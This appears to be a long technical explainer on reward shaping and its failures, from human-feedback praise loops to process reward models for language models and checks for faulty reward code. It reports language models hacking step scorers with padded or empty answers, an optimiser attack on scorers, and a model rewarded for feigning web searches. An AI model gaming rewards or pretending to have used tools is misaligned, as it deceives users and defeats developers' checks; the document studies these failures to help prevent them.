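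Reaching the goal ends the reward, so an agent may earn more by repeating a loop that people approve of than by finishing the task. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. At γ = 1, no finite reward for the last step can exceed the return from endlessly repeating a loop with positive total reward. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step has a return of about 50, and a trainer whose keys give rewards of 1 and −1 will struggle to make finishing worth more than that.

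### What happens when the agent values future praise

Earlier systems had mostly avoided the problem by discounting heavily, though nobody had pointed out the pattern. Knox and Stone found discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9 in most of them. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept 13% of its weight. Their system, TAMER, used γ = 0. It learns a model of the reward a person would give for each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

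Their first experiment tested what happens when an agent plans further ahead. They took reward models that TAMER had learned from 19 Mountain Car trainers and used each one, unchanged, as the reward function for a version of Sarsa. The agents trained at various discount factors for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each.

With all 19 models at γ = 1, and 18 of them at γ = 0.99, the agent performed as badly as possible: the car failed to reach the hilltop before time ran out. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the learning algorithm was working. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all five went in circuits. Many agents drove well at first but quickly got worse, so a designer who stopped training early could have missed the problem.

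The trainers in this experiment had taught an agent that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to one that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which each person trained an agent at the discount factor being tested. The agent had to cross a 30-cell grid to a goal at least 19 steps away. It updated its plan 40 times between moves, so the trainer quickly saw the effect of new feedback. Training stopped after the agent reached the goal five times or took 300 steps.

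The 42 trainers were split among discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Agents reached the goal less often as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), and the difference between 0 and 0.9 is probably real too (p = 0.03). With only eight to ten people per group, the experiment couldn't distinguish 0.7 from 0.

The trainers did adapt somewhat. Those working with higher discount factors gave less praise relative to punishment, and one reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." But 35 of the 42 final reward models still contained at least one loop with a positive total. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised had created such a loop. A general bias towards praise therefore makes loops more likely, but they can also form without one if a few steps are rewarded generously and the steps that undo them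 are punished too little.

### Incentives or messages

Trainers may create these loops because they don't think of praise as something the learner will try to accumulate. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared the hypothesis that people use rewards as incentives, expecting the learner to maximise the total, with the hypothesis that they use rewards as messages, expecting the learner to infer which actions are correct.

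Both hypotheses predict the same feedback when someone teaches a single action, so distinguishing them required a task with several steps. Participants taught a virtual dog to walk across a grid of nine tiles to a house in the top-right corner. The correct path ran up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles were a garden that the dog had to avoid. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

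Suppose a trainer gives a dog 0.5 in praise for every step along the path or out of the garden, a scolding of −0.5 for every wrong step, and a treat worth 1 for entering the house. From the last tile before the house, the dog can step down into the garden, left onto the path, up, and right to where it started. The rewards for one lap are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Repeating the loop forever is worth 24.6 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, but 0.35 with γ = 0.7. The dog should loop rather than enter the house at any γ above about 0.83.

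In the first experiment, 39 people rated isolated moves by 24 dogs. The ratings from 36 of them added up to a positive total for a six-step loop through the garden, and the average total across all participants was 1.20. Most people also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback, so they knew that later praise could make up for a scolding. Only one participant's responses resembled those of a teacher using incentives.

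In a second experiment, 37 people watched a single dog improve over several days, without knowing that its behaviour was scripted. By the last day the dog had performed perfectly for two days, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a positive total reward when it walked the six-step loop.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed these experiments and added others. At γ = 0.99, the feedback from 38 of the original 39 people would have led a reward-maximising dog into a loop. These participants used reward and punishment about equally overall, which again shows that loops don't depend on a general bias towards praise. Limiting the scale to physical rewards and punishments, or to spoken ones, made no detectable difference.

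When the scripted dog performed perfectly for seven days, people praised it less, and the average total reward for the six-step loop fell to 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. But people still rewarded the correct steps before the house at an average of 0.43, so other loops may still have yielded a positive total.

The longer paper also tested what people do when a learner exploits their feedback. In each of three experiments, 180 participants taught learners that responded to their feedback. Four of the six types of learner maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about which actions the teacher considered correct. The learner was a dog in the first two experiments, and in the third a child learning to walk to the bathroom without stepping on the carpet.

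People taught all six types of learner to stay on the path. They had much less success getting the reward maximisers to finish, because these learners kept collecting praise along the way. Simulated teachers who rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes could teach every type within the same ten days, so the task was not too hard. Human teachers kept rewarding the intermediate steps, although they had been told that their bonus depended on the learner's performance. They didn't reduce those rewards more for reward maximisers than for the other learners. In the first experiment, they even gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting rewards.

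This is compatible with Knox and Stone's finding that trainers adapt, because the two studies measured different things. Knox and Stone compared total praise with total punishment, and an agent that wanders in circles gives its trainer more to punish. Ho and colleagues measured the reward for the same correct steps. A trainer can punish more often without reducing the praise that makes the loop worthwhile for the agent.

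The results are strong evidence against using ordinary people's feedback as a reward to be maximised, but they don't prove that people never use incentives. The learners had no preferences of their own, whereas a real dog might get tired of walking in circles. Participants who expected the learners to do the same could have seen less need to prevent loops from yielding a net positive reward.

### Discounting future praise

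The simplest remedy is to set γ to 0 for human feedback, as TAMER does. The dog then never steps into the garden to earn praise later. But Knox and Stone point out that the reward model can then describe only how to act, not what to achieve. An agent that values future reward can work from a simple goal, find a better route than its trainer knows and replan if something blocks the path. With γ = 0, the trainer has to show which action is right in each new situation.

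The trainer must also consider each action's long-term effects. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compares learners on a 10 × 10 grid under different kinds of feedback. When the feedback was an ordinary reward, Q-learning did well, but TAMER did badly because it ignored everything after the next step. Heavy discounting therefore suits judgements about actions but not rewards that arrive only with the outcome.

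Opinions differ on how far TAMER scales. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) cites studies in which TAMER failed as environments became more complex. Bahrpeyma, however, describes a 2018 version that used deep networks and learned tasks from screen images after short training sessions.

If the task has a base reward, the designer can discount the two signals differently. One method that Najar and Chetouani describe learns Q-values from the base reward alone and uses the model of human feedback, Ĥ, only to choose actions:

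action = the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)

The weight β decreases over time, as in policy invariant explicit shaping. Praise never enters the value estimates, so the agent can't learn to value a loop for the praise it will bring. Bad feedback can still misdirect the agent while β is large.

Knox and Stone also proposed removing the end of the episode, by having the agent experience a move from the goal back to the start, so that finishing would no longer cut off future praise. In a follow-up, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), they found that the bias towards praise caused problems even in such continuing tasks when the learner updated states near its current position more often than others.

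### Reading feedback as a judgement on the action

Feedback can also tell the agent how an action compares with its usual behaviour. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of following the current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If an action is worth 7 and the current policy is worth 5, the advantage is 2. Once the agent always takes that action, the policy is worth 7 too and the advantage is zero. This fits a trainer who praises improvement and loses interest once the agent has mastered a step.

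COACH, an algorithm from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), uses the trainer's feedback f in place of an estimated advantage. After each action it changes the policy's parameters w by

w ← w + αf∇ ln π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action and the gradient ∇ gives the direction that increases it. Praise makes the action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. In the garden loop, the scolding makes the dog less likely to step off the path, and the praise for the next three steps doesn't offset it.

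This approach cannot freely reuse old feedback, because a judgement about an improving agent becomes outdated as the agent changes. Bahrpeyma notes that COACH's convergence result is local and assumes that feedback is an advantage. Ho and colleagues' participants fit that assumption only partly, since their praise shrank as the dog improved but was still well above zero after a week of perfect behaviour. The extra praise should do little harm in COACH, because it mainly reinforces what the agent already does.

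### Policy shaping

Policy shaping goes further and treats feedback as a label that says whether an action was right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced a Bayesian method called Advise, which estimates from these labels how likely each action is to be correct. It then multiplies the resulting policy π_F by the policy π_R learned from the base reward:

π(a | s) ∝ π_R(a | s) × π_F(a | s)

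Suppose a trainer labels actions correctly 80% of the time, and exactly one of two actions is right. If the trainer approves the first action twice, the odds in its favour become 0.8² to 0.2², or 16 to 1. If the agent would choose that action with probability 0.3 based on the base reward alone, combining this with the trainer's feedback raises the probability to 0.87. Further praise raises it again but adds nothing to the agent's return, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the action and repeating it for more praise.

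Griffith and colleagues report that Advise copes well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback. According to Najar and Chetouani, Advise outperformed both adding the feedback to the reward and two methods that used the feedback to choose actions. But a label doesn't show how much better one action is than another, and Advise requires an estimate of how reliable the trainer is. A trainer who is consistently wrong can make the agent confident in a bad action. Bahrpeyma lists no formal guarantee for the method.

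Two recent methods also learn from people's feedback without making praise a reward for the agent to accumulate. *CueLearner* (2025) trains a model of a person's relative feedback, then uses it to guide exploration or to adjust the actions of a trained policy. Designers can limit how far the adjusted action strays from the original, which matters because the feedback covers only situations the original policy encountered. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) treats a correction as evidence for a whole set of acceptable actions, so that a robot doesn't copy one imprecise correction too closely.

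All these methods can still misinterpret what the trainer meant. In the 2019 analysis, 16 of the 39 people in the first dog experiment tended to reward any step onto a path tile, even one leading away from the house. A learner that treats such rewards as labels has little reason to prefer moving toward the house. Thomaz and colleagues found that 15 of their 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot what to use next. An algorithm that applies this praise to the robot's previous action reinforces the wrong behaviour. Najar and Chetouani report that performance improved significantly when trainers had a separate way to suggest future actions.

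A designer can also put human knowledge into the reward without asking for approval. Bahrpeyma describes a 2021 method by Okudo and Yamada that asks people to name intermediate states on the way to the goal and converts these into a potential. People find such states easier to supply than numerical potentials, and with a correct implementation the resulting bonuses can't make a loop the best policy. However, the trainer can no longer correct individual actions as they happen.

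## Scoring the intermediate steps of language models

No human trainer can read every solution a language model writes during training, so developers often train a second model to judge them. A process reward model scores each intermediate step of a solution. It gives quick feedback, as a human trainer watching would, and a language model can exploit it in a similar way. If training adds up the scores, the language model gets a higher total by writing more steps.

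In these tasks, the state is the question plus everything written so far, and each action adds a step, usually a line or a short paragraph. The base reward is often based only on the final answer, so a wrong solution of twenty steps gets a single zero, which doesn't show where the reasoning failed. A process reward model gives a score after every step, typically between 0 and 1.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores of whether a step is correct from estimates of how likely the step is to lead to the right answer. Such an estimate would make a natural potential function for reward shaping. Adding up the estimates themselves is a mistake, because the model then earns credit at every later step for progress it made earlier.

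If the scorer gives a high score to every restatement of the same idea, a language model can earn reward by repeating itself, much as an agent can by going around a cycle. A written solution can't strictly contain a cycle, because each step makes it longer and so it never returns to an earlier state. But with γ = 1, as is usual here, only the maximum response length limits the total reward from repetition.

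### Long runs of empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned a reward equal to its score. Six extra steps scored at 0.9 each therefore earned a total reward of 5.4, more than the reward for a correct answer.

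The model solved 24.9% of the problems before training and 30.6% after training on correctness alone. With step scores added, it solved only 11.2% after one pass through the training questions and did worse after later passes.

The model's solutions had filled up with steps that did not help solve the problem. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93. Later steps were single words and an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score adds to the total. The whole response scored 146, of which a correct answer could have contributed at most 5.

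The scorer's training labels probably contributed to the problem. To label a step, Gao and colleagues had another model finish the solution eight times from that point and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step doesn't prevent the other model from solving the problem, so it can easily count as correct.

Some common remedies don't remove the incentive to pad solutions. Gao and colleagues lengthened a correct solution by adding nonsense steps, repeating a middle step or repeating the last sentence. Even with a fixed penalty per step, some padded versions earned a higher return than the original. Averaging the scores instead of adding them failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough, because copies of a high-scoring sentence raise the average.

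### Capping the scores or cancelling them

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score p and discards anything above zero:

reward for a step = min(p − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step scored 0.98 receives a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.6 receives −0.3. Extra steps can no longer raise the total reward, and poor ones lower it.

Clip only gives penalties, so it can encourage stopping early, as the step costs did in the corridor. With this threshold, a correct solution of 25 steps that each score 0.7 would lose 5 in total, which cancels the reward for its answer. The threshold has to be low enough that ordinary sound steps are not penalized.

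The second repair, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

reward for step k = pₖ − pₖ₊₁

The step before the last keeps its whole score, and the last step gets nothing because the correctness reward already covers it. Suppose a solution has four steps and the first three score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. In general,

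(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + pₖ₋₁ = p₁

where k is now the number of steps. Ten empty steps in the middle would leave this total unchanged.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but has the opposite sign, since ordinary shaping subtracts the current potential from the next one. It is a form of look-ahead advice with γ = 1 and a potential equal to minus the step's score. However, it omits the correction that look-ahead advice requires when the agent chooses an action. From any step before the last, the remaining rewards add up to that step's score plus the reward for correctness.

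Delta can therefore still change which step is best. Suppose one opening step leads to a correct answer 40% of the time and scores 0.9, while another leads to one 50% of the time and scores 0.3. If a correct answer earns a reward of 5, the first step is worth 2.9 (0.9 + 0.4 × 5) and the second is worth 2.8 (0.3 + 0.5 × 5). The model should then prefer the first, even though it is less likely to lead to a correct answer. The possible harm is limited because a higher score can make up for a chance of success that is at most 20 percentage points lower.

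This remainder also lets Delta guide the model. Delta treats step scores much as TAMER treats human feedback. Each score counts only for the step that received it, while correctness counts for every step that led to the answer. Ordinary potential-based shaping would add the same total whichever step the model chose next.

The table shows the accuracy of the trained models on MATH. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word or word fragment, while sampling picks one at random according to the model's probabilities.

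| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correctness and a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Correctness and step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correctness and normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Correctness and normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
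| Correctness and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correctness and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correctness, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse. Both repairs prevented it, but they improved only slightly on training with correctness alone. Gao and colleagues also tried the combination on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Greedy accuracy on MATH was 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than with correctness alone in four models and 0.4 points lower in the fifth. Accuracy with sampling was higher in all five, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that adding up step scores does harm than that repaired step scores help.

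### Valuing a solution by its worst step

A single false step can invalidate a proof. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called PURE that is based on this idea. Developers who use step scores to pick the best of several finished solutions often compare the lowest score in each, and PURE applies the same rule during training. The return is the solution's lowest score for every step up to and including the worst one, and zero for every step after it.

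Suppose three steps score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8, on a scale where wrong steps score below zero. If each step's return is the sum of its own score and all later scores, the returns are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.8, so training would encourage even the wrong step. PURE gives returns of −0.5, −0.5 and 0, which discourages the wrong step and the step that led to it.

In code, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight and leaves the rest of the training program unchanged:

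weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / sum over all steps j of exp(−rⱼ/T)

A small T puts almost all the weight on the lowest score if that score is clearly below the others. The weights add up to 1, so the total lies between the lowest and highest scores no matter how many steps the model writes.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The summed rule favoured planning steps, which scored well, over attempts at the solution, which sometimes contained errors, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

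With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. The next table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks for three starting models. The last column gives results for training with step scores on every problem and a correctness reward on a tenth of them.

| Starting model | Before training | Correctness only | Step scores only | Step scores and some correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
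| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with step scores also took only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as training on correctness alone. But the 53.3% overstates the advantage, because 4.5 points of its five-point lead over correctness alone come from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The leads on the other two models are smaller but spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

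These figures also come from the best version saved during each run. When trained on step scores alone, the model eventually began to hack the reward in every experiment. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, this happened at training step 270, when the step-based reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. A developer without correct answers to check against would have seen only the rising reward.

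The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that nothing follows. A reply with no reasoning contains no wrong step, so its lowest score is high. This version of the inaction trap disappeared when a tenth of the problems had a correctness reward.

Another failure came from the baseline, the average result that training subtracts to decide whether an attempt was better than usual. An early version subtracted an average score at every step, which penalised solutions with more steps. The model learned to write a single very long step, which left no intermediate steps to score. Calculating the baseline per token (a word or word fragment) instead of per step removed the bias.

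Repetition returned in a run with doubled step scores, where Cheng and colleagues noticed long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked as correct. The first appeared at training step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Incorrect responses had been growing repetitive earlier without harming training. Giving no reward to responses that a program flagged as repetitive didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

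### Hacking without extra steps

PURE's scorer was good by the usual standard. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, it slightly beat the best result the benchmark's creators had reported. Yet it still scored "Happy Birthday" favorably. Liu and colleagues warn that a scorer's accuracy on such tests may not match its usefulness in training.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a solution or padding it with redundant language usually changed its score by less than 0.1, so the scorers were not simply rewarding length. They were less reliable at detecting errors. Pairing solutions with unrelated questions typically lowered scores from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B by about 0.8 but hardly changed those from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. When solutions contained invented assumptions, the Qwen scorer gave some the lowest possible score and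 barely changed the scores of others.

They then trained a small model on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, using step scores as its only reward. The model reached rewards above 0.9 while solving less than 4% of the problems. They attribute 43% of the increase in reward to style. The low accuracy alone proves little, because the problems were very hard for a model of that size. The stronger evidence against the step scores is that they were nearly perfect for wrong solutions.

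Tiwari and colleagues use the last step's score as the reward for a whole solution with Skywork, and the lowest step score with Qwen. Neither rule directly rewards extra steps, but the model exploited both. With Skywork, it wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. With Qwen, it wrote very little and avoided errors by leaving out substance, much as PURE's model did. Changing how training combines the scores can stop it from rewarding repetition, but can't make the scores themselves accurate.

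The scorers did differ under a separate attack, in which Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. For the smallest Skywork model, the tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and they also raised the scores of solutions not used in the search. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35 in the strongest attack, and the Qwen scorer's average fell. The Qwen scorer resisted this attack best, but it still rewarded empty answers in training.

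### Rewarding progress in agents that use tools

In some tasks, a program can check intermediate steps directly. Chen and colleagues' ViStep-RL, for example, required agents to inspect images, store what they found and use it later to answer a question. An episode counts as strictly complete only if the agent establishes every required piece of evidence, can trace it to its source and gives the right answer.

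Researchers proved that step rewards add up to zero around every loop only if each one is the difference in a potential, a score given to each state. They therefore expected that rewarding the change in progress at every step would work better than rewarding its level. They tested this on three versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model, all trained for the same length of time.

| Progress reward | Strict completion, 500 episodes | Strict completion, 200 held-out episodes |
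|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| Level of progress at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |

Rewarding changes did better than rewarding levels by 3.2 points on the main test, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.6. The difference was 3.5 points on the held-out episodes, which Chen and colleagues selected without looking at any model's results.

The level reward could mislead these agents because the training rule makes an action more likely if its own reward is positive. Suppose an agent has completed three of a task's ten equal parts. Under the level reward, an action that achieves nothing still receives 0.3. A failed tool call receives 0.2 after a 0.1 penalty, so training encourages it too. If the reward counted only changes in progress, the useless action would receive 0 and the failed call would receive -0.1.

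The level reward did slightly worse than no progress reward, but the difference is only 6 episodes in 500 and could be chance. Rewarding changes did better than no progress reward by 10 episodes in 500, but this benefit is also uncertain, and Chen and colleagues give no interval for it. On the main test, agents without a progress reward established a larger share of the required evidence than agents rewarded for changes (54.1% against 51.8%), though the order was reversed on the held-out episodes. The interval they do report covers variation between test episodes but not between training runs, and they report only one run for each version.

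Results from a 7-billion-parameter model give clearer support for rewarding progress. When trained with a reward for the final answer only, spread over all the actions in an attempt, the model strictly completed 48.5% of 200 episodes. With the reward for changes in progress, spread the same way, it completed 54.0%. Completion rose to 60.0% when each action was instead judged by its own reward.

### Small bonuses that misfired

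AI companies have described similar mistakes in models they released. OpenAI reported in late 2025 that a bug in training had rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking" and said it accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. Like the soccer robot's reward for touching the ball, the bonus rewarded an action that often accompanies good work.

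The effects of a reward for style can spread well beyond the setting it was written for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing number of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to a reward meant to encourage playful language in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, this reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of all mentions of goblins.

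During training, mentions of the creatures rose by almost the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions, where the bonus didn't apply. OpenAI then found many such mentions in the data it used to train GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes a phrase more common, the model's responses become training examples, and those examples make the phrase more common still.

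This loop runs through successive rounds of training, so no test of a single episode would reveal it. Removing the reward is not enough, because the examples remain in the training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding tool.

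Neither account shows how often small bonuses cause unwanted behaviour, since companies have little reason to write about the ones that worked. But in both cases, the behaviour reached users before OpenAI corrected it. OpenAI notes that the goblins appeared gradually, without the failed evaluation or sudden change in a training measurement that usually indicates a bug.

### When step scores are worth adding

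The best argument for scoring intermediate steps is that rewarding correctness alone can't teach a model to solve problems it never solves. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding correctness alone raised its success rate to only 10.2%. When they also rewarded the model for reaching any of five intermediate results, as judged by another language model, the rate rose to 92.2%.

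Clay and colleagues call this setup idealised. They wrote the list of valid intermediate results for one problem whose solution they knew, so their scorer was far more accurate than a general one could be. The experiment shows that good step scores can help a model find a solution it would rarely reach otherwise, but not that such scores are available for thousands of different problems or that the model became better at mathematics in general.

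Two of their other results show the limits of partial credit. In one, they first trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct solution, so that it never solved the problem. Training with step scores then raised its average reward to about 0.6, but it still never gave the right answer. In a simpler task, a model had to produce an exact film quotation and received credit for coming close. Partial credit raised a small model's success rate from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% when only exact matches were rewarded. But when the model already produced the quotation fairly often, partial credit led to fewer exact matches than the exact-match reward did, probably because near misses earned almost as much.

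Step scores therefore help most when success is rare. If a model already solves a fair share of its training problems, rewarding correctness alone is a strong alternative, as Gao and colleagues' small gains suggest. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Liu and colleagues find from the wider literature that step scores often beat whole-solution scores for choosing among finished answers, but that the advantage is less clear in training, where noisy scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

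The difference probably comes from how strongly each method optimizes against the scorer. Choosing the best of sixteen answers can exploit a scorer's mistake only if one of the sixteen happens to benefit from it. Training makes such answers more common, then builds on them in the next round.

Better scorers may narrow the gap. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) alternate between training the scorer and training the language model, so the scorer trains on the model's latest attempts. The scorer learns to rate expert solutions above the model's failures, without labels for individual steps. To limit reward hacking, *rePIRL* compares average scores instead of totals, so a solution cannot score higher just by being longer. Wu and colleagues report that training with these scores matched training on checked answers, and that the scores were a useful early signal when all the training problems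 were hard. But the method still checks final answers to decide which attempts failed, so it too depends on problems with known answers.

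## Checking reward code and watching training for loops

Most shaped rewards come with no proof that they are safe, so the designer has to test them. The easiest test is to score a few hand-written trajectories (sequences of states and actions) under the full reward before training. During training, the designer records base reward and shaping reward separately to see whether the agent is getting better at the task or only collecting bonuses. Afterwards, the designer watches the agent and trains another without the bonus for comparison. Published work usually tests shaped rewards much less thoroughly than this.

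### How designers write rewards in practice

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. In a second study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, designed a reward for a small grid world. The agent's goal was to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. Food was in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

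Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout.

One participant set the reward at 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and −1 when it was both. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. A rough calculation for the hardest layout, where the food is nine steps from the water, shows why. The agent earns 0.3 on each step to the food, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating before it gets thirsty, and −1 on each step back. The round trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step,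 while drinking earns about 0.3 per step.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when food and water were close together, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. Testing only the easy layout would therefore have missed at least 11 faulty rewards. Booth and colleagues attribute the mistakes to rating each state separately, which 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

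Trial and error can also overfit a reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. Changing γ can matter as much as changing the algorithm. When Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, the ranking at γ = 0.99 had almost no correlation with the ranking at γ = 0.8 (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). These results come from one small task, but they suggest retesting a reward after any change to γ or the algorithm.

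Published research has similar problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 included shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Of the ten papers they studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the base reward or discussed whether it was safe. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. A reader needs all of these to calculate whether a loop is worthwhile for the agent.

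Knox and colleagues also proposed eight sanity checks for rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general method for validating driving rewards. It described checking by hand for rewards that encourage unwanted behaviour as impractical in a domain as complex as driving. Hand-written trajectories can still catch the worst mistakes, though they can't cover every case.

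### Before training: score good and bad behaviour

One sanity check compares two trajectories where everyone would agree which is better. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine driving rewards they could test gave the crash a higher return.

A related check calculates how high the crash rate can be before driving earns less than staying parked. If a successful trip earns 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0, the two options earn the same on average when one trip in six ends in a crash, since 5/6 × 10 − 1/6 × 50 = 0. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would still earn more than staying parked at 2,000 times the crash rate roughly estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

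For a shaped reward, a designer can write five short trajectories:

- finish the task by a good route
- repeat one lap of a suspected loop, then finish
- repeat the lap until time runs out
- do nothing until time runs out
- end the episode early in failure

The first trajectory should have the highest return. Knox and colleagues left out discounting because they were judging the definition of the task, but a designer looking for loops should use the learner's γ, since the agent maximises the discounted return. The designer should compute the scores with the code that will run in training, after any clipping, and include the hardest layout. The same trajectories can be used to check the shaping sums numerically. Scoring hand-coded policies can also expose a faulty base reward, as it did when Osei scored the cleaning robot's exploiter and honest policies.

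With more trajectories, the designer can measure how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If a person ranks a successful trip above staying parked and staying parked above a crash, but the reward reverses the last two, then two of the three pairs agree and the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if all the trajectories start under the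 same conditions.

In a study with 11 practitioners, they picked a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions. But the coefficient gives every pair equal weight. Ten trajectories make 45 pairs, and if the only disagreement is one pair in which looping scores above finishing, the coefficient is still 0.96. The designer therefore has to look at the disagreements as well as the coefficient.

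Whole trajectories don't show which action earned an undeserved bonus, so Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, restore a recorded moment in the simulator and run it twice. An agent uses the object in front of it in one run and stands still in the other. The difference in reward shows which choice the shaping favours.

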